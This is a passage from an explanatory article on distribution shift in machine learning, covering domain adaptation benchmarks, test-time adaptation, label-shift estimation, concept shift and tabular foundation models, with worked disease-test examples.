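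Half the inputs in each domain have the label 1, so the lower bound from the previous section is 0 here, as Zhao and colleagues point out. This problem is therefore separate from unequal class proportions. The example shows that the training objective does not prevent a network from learning such a harmful transformation, but it doesn't show how often real networks learn one.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to recognise digits in four adaptation tasks, using MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street. Digit frequencies differed between source and target. Target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

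They attribute the decline to the difference in class proportions, and report a similar pattern on datasets they deliberately unbalanced. This fits the theorem, but a harmful transformation like the one above or ordinary overfitting could produce the same curve. Tachet des Combes and colleagues provide more direct evidence. On 100 tasks, a version of DANN that accounts for class proportions improved on the original by 6.55% on average.

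### RLSbench

Class proportions rarely change alone. During the COVID-19 epidemic, for instance, the share of positive tests changed along with treatment, the age of the infected and the virus. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests adaptation methods on data where the appearance of each class differs between domains and the class proportions also change by a controlled amount.

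Garg and colleagues formed 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. Examples include photographs and sketches, or tumour images from different hospitals. Class proportions differed little within these pairs. The researchers resampled only the target to change its class proportions, at five levels from no added change to a severe one. With two random draws at each level, this gave 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 methods, including a source-only baseline that ignores the target data.

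When the class proportions changed little or not at all, the adaptation methods often beat the baseline. Under the most severe change, the popular methods generally did worse than the baseline, except for Noisy Student, which trains a new model on an old model's predictions. Some methods were less affected on text. Earlier researchers had found this weakness in adversarial alignment, and Garg and colleagues found it in several other kinds of adaptation.

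The results also varied greatly between datasets. The table gives the accuracy of four methods on some of the image datasets, averaged over all five levels of severity. BN-adapt recalculates some of the network's internal averages from target data, and FixMatch trains the network on its own confident predictions for target images.

| Dataset | Source only | BN-adapt | DANN | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
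| Rendered and real objects (VisDA) | 53.4% | 60.0% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Tumour images (Camelyon) | 77.0% | 85.7% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Groups of related objects (Entity30) | 69.8% | 68.1% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 69.0% | 65.5% | 60.1% | 68.4% |
| Average of all 11 image datasets | 68.9% | 69.7% | 70.9% | 73.4% |

On average, DANN gained two percentage points over the baseline. That average includes a gain of 16 points on VisDA and a loss of 9 points on satellite images. DANN did slightly worse than the baseline on the two tabular datasets, scoring 77.2% against 77.4% when predicting income and 56.4% against 57.6% when predicting whether patients would return to hospital.

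Changing class proportions can't fully explain the loss on satellite images. When Garg and colleagues added two corrections for class proportions, DANN's accuracy there fell further, from 60.1% to 54.5%. The corrections rely on the network's own predictions and may have failed. Alignment may also have matched the wrong classes, as in the one-dimensional example.

### Test-time adaptation

BN-adapt is a simple form of test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model using unlabelled test data. Many neural networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract the average from each internal signal and divide by its standard deviation. BN-adapt replaces the averages and standard deviations from the source data with those from the target data. This works well if, say, a new camera makes every picture darker. But the averages also depend on how common each class is, so BN-adapt can work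 poorly when class proportions change.

Suppose a blood measurement averages 10 in healthy patients and 20 in diseased patients, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Half the source patients are diseased, so the overall average is 15, and a model that calls every above-average patient diseased misclassifies 0.6% of patients. If only 20% of the target patients are diseased, the overall average drops to 12. Adapting the model to this new average makes it call anyone above 12 diseased, including 16% of the healthy patients, and its error rate rises to about 13%, whereas without adaptation it would have stayed at 0.6%. In a batch containing only healthy patients, the adapted model would call about half of them diseased.

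TENT, another common method, adjusts a few parameters to make the model's predictions on the test data more confident. This is reasonable if the predictions are mostly right. In the earlier example of a hospital where all the labels are reversed, TENT would make the model more confident in its wrong answers.

In the RLSbench experiments, the accuracy of BN-adapt and TENT could fall substantially at the two most severe levels of shift in class proportions. When corrected for class proportions, they often outperformed all the other methods at the most severe level, which suggests that the changed proportions had caused much of the drop.

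*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) tests similar methods on CLIP, a large model pretrained on captioned images, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. Methods that adjust normalisation layers did comparatively poorly on natural changes in the images and on fine distinctions between classes, but much better on corrupted images. Many methods that did well on the first two kinds of test fell to the middle of the ranking on corrupted images.

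The paper also tested label shift by letting images of the same class arrive close together. The methods designed for CLIP remained fairly stable, though they did not use information about which classes were common. They did better than BN-adapt and TENT did in RLSbench, but the models, methods and data all differ, so it is hard to say why.

There seems to be much less evidence on test-time adaptation when p(y|x) changes. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that keep adapting as the data change, the literature mostly addresses covariate shift. Another survey, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), says that label shift arises naturally in medical screening and fraud detection. The usual tests on corrupted or restyled images are a poor guide to how well a method would work there.

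A model that adapts continually can also learn from its own wrong predictions and then make more of them. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) cites this accumulation of errors as one reason adaptation without labels can become unstable when a shift is long or severe. In the blood test, a model that has started to diagnose healthy patients with the disease would learn from those diagnoses what the disease looks like.

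### Choosing a method without target labels

Researchers have to choose an adaptation method, set hyperparameters such as the strength of alignment, and decide when to stop training. Without target labels, they often choose whatever gives the highest accuracy on held-out source data, which can be misleading even if they have picked a good method. In the digit experiments of Zhao and colleagues, source training accuracy was still rising after target accuracy had started to fall, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

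Garg and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point in this way lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on images and 8 on tabular data, compared with stopping at the point of highest target accuracy, which requires target labels. On images, the loss was larger when class proportions changed more.

They also report that many studies do not explain how they chose their hyperparameters, and that many methods use target labels to choose them. A user without target labels is likely to get lower accuracy than those methods' published results.

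Importance-weighted validation, which Sugiyama recommended for comparing models, is reliable under covariate shift but fails under the concept shift in the table above. It would estimate an error of 20% for following the test and 68% for calling everyone healthy, so it would select the first rule, although the second is better.

In some experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse cross-validation instead. The researcher trains a model on the source, uses it to label the target inputs, trains a second model on those labels, and tests the second model on held-out source data. A poor result suggests that the adaptation has lost information, but a good one shows only that the two models are consistent. In the hospital with reversed labels, the first model would mislabel most patients, but the second would learn the same rule from those labels and do well on the source.

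The ranking of methods also changes with the kind of data. When Garg and colleagues corrected for class proportions, FixMatch did best overall on images, and CDANN, their name for CDAN, did best on tables. On text, a source-only model did best, with its predictions adjusted for the new class proportions. The WhyShift results from the previous section suggest a similar problem with concept shift, since a model's accuracy on the source was sometimes a poor guide to its accuracy on the target.

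Class proportions change little in most popular benchmarks, so a method can reach the top through strong alignment, even though strong alignment causes errors when the proportions do change. A highly ranked method can probably handle a change of image style, but it may still fail in a clinic where the disease it detects has become rarer.

### When alignment helps

Alignment can still improve accuracy. Ganin and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and tested it on the same kind of digits blended into patches of colour photographs. Its accuracy was 52% without adaptation and 77% with DANN, compared with 96% for a network trained on labelled target images. In an experiment with synthetic and real traffic signs, DANN raised accuracy from 79% to 89%. On Office-31, it raised accuracy from 64% to 73% with Amazon product pictures as the source and webcam pictures as the target.

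These are favourable conditions for alignment. Blending a digit into a photograph changes neither its label nor how often each digit occurs, and a traffic sign means the same thing in a synthetic image as in a real one. If each class also resembles its counterpart in the other domain more than it resembles any other class there, matching the feature distributions will tend to align each class with its counterpart. The RLSbench results on VisDA and tumour images show that the gains can be large on more realistic data too.

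Alignment can fail even under fairly good conditions. DANN raised accuracy from 55% to 74% when adapting from SVHN to MNIST, but it did not improve a network trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN, which stayed at about 25%. Ganin and colleagues suggest that the results probably differed because of how much the two domains' features overlapped before adaptation. The features were already much more mixed in the SVHN-trained network than in the MNIST-trained one, which separated the domains strongly.

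Adaptation does not always require similar feature distributions either. Ganin and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding on the Amazon reviews. Features learned by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies helped a classifier adapt to new products, even though they made the source and target easier to tell apart than in the original data. Adding DANN brought the source and target closer together and improved accuracy on most product pairs, so alignment still helped.

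The researchers who blended the digits made the target data themselves, so they knew that the labels and their proportions had not changed. A hospital doesn't know this about its new patients, so before it uses alignment, it needs some evidence about how common the disease is among them and whether the same findings still indicate it.

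## What can be done about the other shifts?

Researchers who cannot assume covariate shift have to assume that something else stays the same between source and target, or collect more information. Label shift is the easiest of the other shifts to correct, because unlabelled target data are enough if only the class proportions differ. Correcting conditional shift requires further assumptions about how each class can change, and correcting concept shift usually requires target labels or extra measurements.

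### Estimating class frequencies under label shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a model to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. At first, about 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and the model flags about the same share. In January it flags 5%. The true rate may be even higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to classify doubtful cases as healthy.

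Their method, black box shift estimation (BBSE), works out the true rate from the model's predictions, written ŷ. Under label shift p(x|y) stays the same, so the model flags the same share of pneumonia patients as before, and the same share of everyone else. Therefore

p_T(ŷ) = Σ p_S(ŷ|y) p_T(y)

where the sum runs over the classes. The researcher finds the left-hand side by counting predictions on unlabelled target data, and measures p_S(ŷ|y) on labelled source data held back from training. Only the class frequencies p_T(y) are then unknown.

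In the label-shift row of the disease test, 32% of target patients test positive. The test detects 80% of the diseased and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy. If q is the share of diseased patients in the target, then

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.32

which gives q = 0.2, the correct answer. Assuming covariate shift gave 39.2% for the same data. The estimate also gives the importance weights p_T(y)/p_S(y), which the researcher can use to retrain the model or to adjust its predicted probabilities as in the first section.

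BBSE needs two assumptions besides label shift. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, since otherwise the researcher doesn't know how the model classifies its members. The model must also respond differently to different classes. With two classes, it must flag diseased and healthy patients at different rates, and with more classes the matrix of rates p_S(ŷ|y) must be invertible. The researcher can check this second assumption on source data.

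The model doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose a much worse test is positive for 60% of the diseased and 50% of the healthy. If 52% of target patients test positive, the equation again gives q = 0.2, but small errors in the 52% now change q much more. With 1,000 target patients, the standard error of q is about 16 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the original test, even if the researcher knows both tests' error rates exactly.

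Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound on the estimation error that depends on the sample sizes, the number of classes, the size of the shift and how well the model separates the classes, but not on the number of inputs. Under covariate shift, by contrast, ten independent test results were enough to reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 weighted records to 46. After submitting the paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had described a forerunner of their estimator in 1966.

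In 2002, Marco Saerens and colleagues published another approach, which uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. It starts from the source class frequencies and averages the model's probabilities over the target patients to get new frequencies. It then adjusts every patient's probability to the new frequencies, averages again, and repeats. In the disease test, the first average is 39.2%, the same as the covariate-shift estimate. The next three are 32.5%, 28.4% and 25.7%, and the sequence approaches 20%. The resulting class frequencies are the ones that make the target data most probable.

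This method requires calibrated probabilities: among patients given an 80% chance of disease, 80% should have it. If a network reported 0.95 and 0.05 where the true figures were 0.8 and 0.2, the method would estimate that 30% of patients were diseased instead of 20%. Modern neural networks are often miscalibrated, so *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) first recalibrates the network, with a correction for systematic bias. It reports better results than BBSE and a later method, Regularized Learning under Label Shifts, across several datasets. It also proves that the likelihood is concave, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one. The model needs no retraining, so the method avoids the problem of importance weights losing their effect in large networks.

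Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the label shift assumption is false, which they can never do for covariate shift. Suppose a test has three results, and 30% of diseased patients and 30% of healthy patients get the middle one. Under label shift, 30% of target patients must also get it, however common the disease is. If 45% do, p(x|y) has changed. With only two possible results, as in our example, any positive rate between 20% and 80% fits some disease rate, so most violations would go unnoticed.

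### Limiting how a class can change

BBSE gives the wrong answer when members of a class look different in the target than in the source. In the conditional-shift row of the disease test, 40% of patients test positive, and the equation gives a disease rate of 33% when the true rate is 50%. To correct the estimate, the researcher needs to know something about how the classes have changed.

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, by Kun Zhang and colleagues, lets both p(y) and p(x|y) change, but each class can change only in location and scale. If x is a single measurement, every member of class y moves from x to a_y x + b_y. The method looks for class frequencies and values of a_y and b_y that make the transformed source inputs match the target inputs.

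In the blood test from the previous section, measurements centre on 10 in healthy patients and 20 in diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Suppose that in the target, 80% of measurements centre on 12 with a standard deviation of 2, and 20% centre on 24 with a standard deviation of 4. If both groups are bell-shaped, two explanations fit these data equally well. The obvious one is that healthy patients' readings rose by 2, diseased patients' readings went from x to 2x − 16, and 20% of patients are diseased. The other is that healthy patients' readings moved to 24, diseased patients' readings moved to 12, and 80% of patients are diseased. To rule out the second, the researcher has to prefer smaller changes or use classes whose distributions have different shapes.

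The location-scale assumption is reasonable for a recalibrated machine or a change in lighting. It would fail for a mutated organism that raises the measurement in only half of the infected, since the diseased group's measurements would then split into two clusters.

Many deep learning methods avoid such an explicit assumption by guessing the target labels. They train a model on the source data, use it to label the target inputs, and align each source class with the target inputs that have the same guessed label. They then update the model and guess again. This works if most of the first guesses are right, but errors can build up, as in test-time adaptation.

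A simple version of the procedure can produce both outcomes. It assigns each patient to the class with the nearer average, recalculates each class's average from the patients assigned to it, and repeats. In the source data the averages are 10 and 20, so the boundary is 15. A new machine adds 2 to every reading, which puts 7% of healthy patients above the boundary.

If half the target patients are diseased, the procedure corrects itself, and the share of healthy patients it mislabels soon falls below 1%. If only 2% are diseased, the healthy patients above the boundary outnumber the diseased ones and pull down the average of the "diseased" group. This lowers the boundary, so the procedure labels even more healthy patients as diseased. The share of healthy patients it mislabels eventually rises from 7% to about 40%, whereas the unadapted model would have stayed at 7%.

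The guessed labels don't reveal the problem, because they come from the model they are supposed to correct. Tachet des Combes and colleagues raise a related doubt about an earlier method that estimates class weights from guessed labels, writing that it isn't clear whether such estimates are accurate even in simple settings.

### Generalised label shift

Label shift in the original inputs is an unrealistic assumption for many image problems. A rendered bus and a photographed bus have no pixels in common, so p(x|y) cannot be the same. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore require label shift only in the features z that a network computes from the image:

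p_S(z|y) = p_T(z|y) for every class y

Under generalised label shift, the proportions of the classes can differ between domains, but some features of the inputs have the same distribution within each class. For digits written in two styles, these features might be the outlines, which could look alike even if the pixels don't.

The features also have to predict the source labels, because a network that gives every image the same features would satisfy this condition but be useless. If the condition holds, the source and target errors of any classifier based on the features add up to at most twice its balanced error rate, defined as its highest error rate within any single class in the source. In the label-shift row of the disease test, with the test result as the feature, the old rule is wrong for 20% of each class. The two errors can therefore add up to at most 40%, and their actual sum is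 40%.

Unlike ordinary alignment, the method allows class proportions to differ between domains. After each pass through the data, it estimates class weights with a version of BBSE that rules out negative weights. It then matches the target features to the weighted source features. In the earlier example where the disease became rarer, ordinary alignment forced 30% of target patients, all of them healthy, into the diseased cluster. Weighting the diseased source cluster by 0.4 and the healthy one by 1.6 makes the two domains match without moving any healthy patients into the diseased cluster.

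Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested this on four image collections after removing 70% of the source images from half of the classes. The table shows target accuracy for DANN, the adversarial method from the previous section, and for their weighted version of it. The last column uses the true class weights, which are not available in practice. Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles.

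| Dataset | No adaptation | DANN | Weighted DANN | DANN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-31 | 75.7% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

On the original datasets, where the class proportions differ less, the weights added 1.2 to 2.7 points. Almost all the benefit comes from weighting the alignment. On the digits, applying the true weights to the alignment alone raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the label predictor raised it to 84.5%. This is good evidence that unequal class proportions caused most of DANN's errors there.

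The accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because each is the highest the network reached on the target at any point in training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declines during training, so the comparison probably doesn't favour their own method.

Matching the weighted features is necessary for generalised label shift but not always sufficient. It is sufficient if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in source and target. The second condition is impossible to check without target labels. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the features matched perfectly and the source error was 0, but the classifier got every target label wrong. Both estimated class weights would be 1 in that example, so the weighted method would make the same mistake as DANN. RLSbench also found that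 correcting for class proportions lowered DANN's accuracy on satellite images.

### What target labels are worth under concept shift

When some target labels are available, a researcher can ask how much the source labels add. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, answer this for posterior drift, where p(x) is essentially the same in both domains but p(y|x) differs. One of their examples is crowdsourcing, where a researcher has many labels from online workers and a few from experts.

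They assume that the more likely label at each input is the same in source and target, so the workers may be less reliable than the experts but not systematically wrong. A number γ measures how much weaker the source labels are. If the probability of label 1 differs from one half by t in the target, it must differ from one half by at least a constant times t^γ in the source. For example, with γ = 2 and a constant of 1, if 90% of experts would choose a label, at least 66% of workers must choose it. If 60% of experts would choose it, at least 51% of workers must.

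Any method that learns from finite data makes more errors than the best possible rule. With n_S source labels and n_T target labels, the smallest excess error that a method can guarantee is proportional to

(n_S^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) + n_T)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

Here d is the number of inputs, β measures how smoothly the target's label probabilities vary with the inputs, and α is larger when those probabilities are less often close to one half. The first brackets contain an effective number of target labels. If γ is 1, each source label is as useful as a target label, apart from a constant. If γ is 2, d is 2 and β is 1, the exponent on n_S is 2/3, so a million source labels are about as useful as 10,000 target labels.

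A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the most similar examples, reaches this rate if it weights the two samples properly. Cai and Wei also give a version that doesn't require the values of α, β or γ. It starts with a few neighbours and adds more until the evidence for one label is strong enough, and its rate is worse by only a logarithmic factor. *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model* (Liu, Li and Shang, 2020) extends the theory to cases where the source probabilities also vary smoothly. The achievable rate then depends on whether the source or target probabilities vary more smoothly.

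This theory covers labels that become noisier, but not labels that reverse. In the concept-shift row of the disease test, the probability of disease after a positive test falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the more likely label changes from diseased to healthy. Extra source labels would only reinforce the wrong prediction. A few target labels would help more. Of 32 target patients, about 16 would test positive, and about 6 of those would be diseased, compared with about 13 if nothing had changed. The task is harder when each record has many inputs and the researcher doesn't know which of them now relate differently to the label.

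### Adapting census models with 32 labels

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much a few target labels help on real tabular data. They used the income, moving and public insurance tasks from the American Community Survey. Each of the 50 US states and one further area served as both source and target, giving 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all. DISDE again attributed the performance drops mainly to shifts in p(y|x). The larger set of source states partly answers the objection that WhyShift's survey comparisons used only three, although all the data still come from one survey.

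Their method writes each row of the table as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and adds a description of the task. A language model turns this text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. A small neural network learns to predict the label from the embeddings of 20,000 source rows, then trains further on 32 labelled target rows. They hope the language model already contains general knowledge about jobs, education and places that the table lacks.

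They first compared the methods without this further training. Among the pairs where the best method led the second best by more than one point, the network with embeddings came first in 85% for income, 78% for moving and 45% for insurance. Further training on 32 target labels raised these shares to 86%, 86% and 56%.

The labels helped most where concept shift was strongest. On the insurance task, they raised the F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest change in p(y|x). In those pairs, the embeddings alone had done worse than ordinary numerical inputs, but the network beat XGBoost by 2.2 points after training on the 32 labels.

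The method needed 64 target labels, because Zeng and colleagues trained it on 32 and used another 32 to choose its settings. The other methods, including those described as having no adaptation, also used the second 32 to choose their settings. On two tasks, using half of the 64 labels for training and half for choosing settings was clearly better than using all of them for choosing settings. On the income task, it was only slightly better.

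Zeng and colleagues also gave the network facts about each state's economy from Wikipedia. After the network was trained on target labels, these facts improved its predictions on insurance but worsened them on moving. One likely reason for the mixed results is that the facts are the same for everyone in a state. A network trained on a single source state gets only one set of them, so it cannot learn how differences between states affect the outcome.

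### Choosing which labels to collect

A researcher who can get only a few target labels can collect them where they are most useful. In WhyShift, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this by collecting labels from the people for whom p(y|x) differed most, such as the college-educated professionals in the income data.

Suppose such a group makes up 10% of the target. Of 500 randomly chosen labels, about 50 will come from it, and an estimate that 40% of its members have high incomes will have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If all 500 labels come from the group, the standard error falls to about 2 points. Choosing people by their recorded inputs doesn't change p(y|x), so it doesn't distort what the model learns about the group.

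Finding the group is difficult because Liu, Wang and colleagues needed labelled target data to do so. A researcher without target labels would have to label a random sample first, then concentrate on the groups where the old model does badly. If the first sample is small, the model will appear to do badly on some of those groups only by chance.

### Recording what is missing

Adding an input variable can also turn a concept shift into a covariate shift, as English proficiency largely did for the income model in Puerto Rico. This requires no target labels once the researcher knows which variable is missing, but both the source and target data must include that variable.

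A proxy may be enough when the missing variable was not recorded in the target. In the first section, the probability of disease after a positive test was 0.9 for older patients and 0.7 for younger ones. Suppose the target clinic does not record age but knows who receives a pension, as 90% of older patients and 10% of younger ones do. If 30% of its patients with a positive test receive a pension, the share a of older patients among them satisfies 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.3, so a is 0.25. The probability of disease after a positive test is therefore 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.75, the correct value.

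This is the BBSE calculation with age in place of the label. It assumes that the link between age and pensions is the same in both places, and that among people with the same age and test result, having a pension is unrelated to having the disease. The source data must also include age. If age is missing there too, the researcher has to infer the hidden groups from several proxies, which requires stronger assumptions.

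Chen, Zaharia and Zou propose a different structure, sparse joint shift, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. The joint distribution of the label and a few of the inputs may change in any way, but the distribution of the remaining inputs given those variables stays the same. Label shift is the special case in which the set of inputs that may change with the label is empty.

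For example, suppose the disease becomes rarer mainly among the young, while the test still detects 80% of the diseased and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy at every age. If 44% of older target patients and 26% of younger ones test positive, the BBSE equation gives disease rates of 40% and 10%. Treating all patients together would give only an average rate. In a real table, the method must also identify which inputs have changed, which is feasible only if few have.

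### Do causal predictors transfer better?

Some researchers try to avoid concept shift by using only inputs that cause the outcome, because its symptoms and other effects may depend more on local conditions.

This can work, but it discards useful information in the other inputs. Suppose half the patients have been exposed to a pollutant, and 60% of them have a disease, compared with 20% of the others. Predicting disease from exposure is wrong for 30% of patients. Predicting it from a cough, which affects 90% of the diseased and 10% of the healthy, is wrong for only 10%. If an allergy season in the target domain makes 30% of the healthy cough, that error rises to 22%, still below 30%. Predicting from exposure, the cause, would be more accurate only if more than about 43% of healthy people coughed.

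*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* found that, on all 16 of its prediction tasks with real tables, models using every input were more accurate than causal models in both the old and the new domain. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to the new domain. This is evidence against choosing inputs by causal reasoning in such tables, but it doesn't rule out causal models doing better where researchers have measured the causes well and the consequences change a great deal.

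### Models trained on artificial shifts

A newer approach trains a model on artificial tables that contain shifts, so that it learns to recognise and handle them. TabPFN and similar models learn from millions of randomly generated tables. For a new table, the user supplies labelled rows along with the rows to predict, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training. The artificial tables usually come from structural causal models, which calculate each variable from its causes and random noise.

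*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) changes these causal models over time. A second random model takes the date as input and determines how the strength of some causal links changes. The generated tables can therefore contain covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture.

Using the model requires labelled data from several past periods, with a date for each row. Suppose the probability of disease after a positive test was 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive years. A model that pooled the years would estimate 0.65, but one that follows the trend could predict 0.4 for the fifth. This works only if the trend continues, and the method would not help a hospital whose only labelled data come from one other hospital.

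Helli and colleagues evaluated the model on 18 datasets by training on earlier periods and testing on later ones. On the eight artificial datasets, its accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 66.5% for the strongest competitor. On the ten real ones, it was 73.6%, compared with 71.2%. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 0.844 compared with 0.749 on the artificial data, but 0.822 compared with 0.820 on the real data. The original TabPFN, one of the competitors, did slightly better than the new model on new data from the same periods as the training data.

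The advantage on real data is therefore small. Helli and colleagues suggest that the artificial datasets had stronger shifts, and that real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. The model's probabilities did become more reliable on the real data, which matters to a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction. The average calibration error fell from 0.083 to 0.062.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, also train on artificial tables with shifts, but for a different purpose. Half of their training tables come from a single set of conditions. Each of the others combines rows from two to four sets, one of which is the original. They create each further set in one of five ways, chosen at random:

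- Three of the five reweight the rows to produce label shift, covariate shift or conditional shift, without changing the causal model. These shifts are mild. The label shift, for instance, would change two equally common classes to about 72% and 28%.
- The other two change about 5% of the variables other than the label, either by setting them to constants or by giving them new rules.

In TAFFY's training tables, the rule that produces the label from its direct causes never changes, although p(y|x) can change when some of those causes are missing from the table. More importantly, the labelled rows and the rows to predict contain the same mixture of conditions. TAFFY therefore learns to handle variety within a table, but its training does not include a shift from labelled source data to a different target.

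Li, Song and colleagues compared TAFFY with other methods on eleven collections of datasets, and it had the best average rank on all of them. In a separate comparison with four fixed competitors, adding the mixed tables improved its average rank from 2.40 to 2.17, and a change to the network's design improved it further to 2.07. None of these standard tests of prediction from tables involved adapting to a new domain, so they don't show how TAFFY would perform if a hospital supplied labelled rows from one place and asked for predictions in another.
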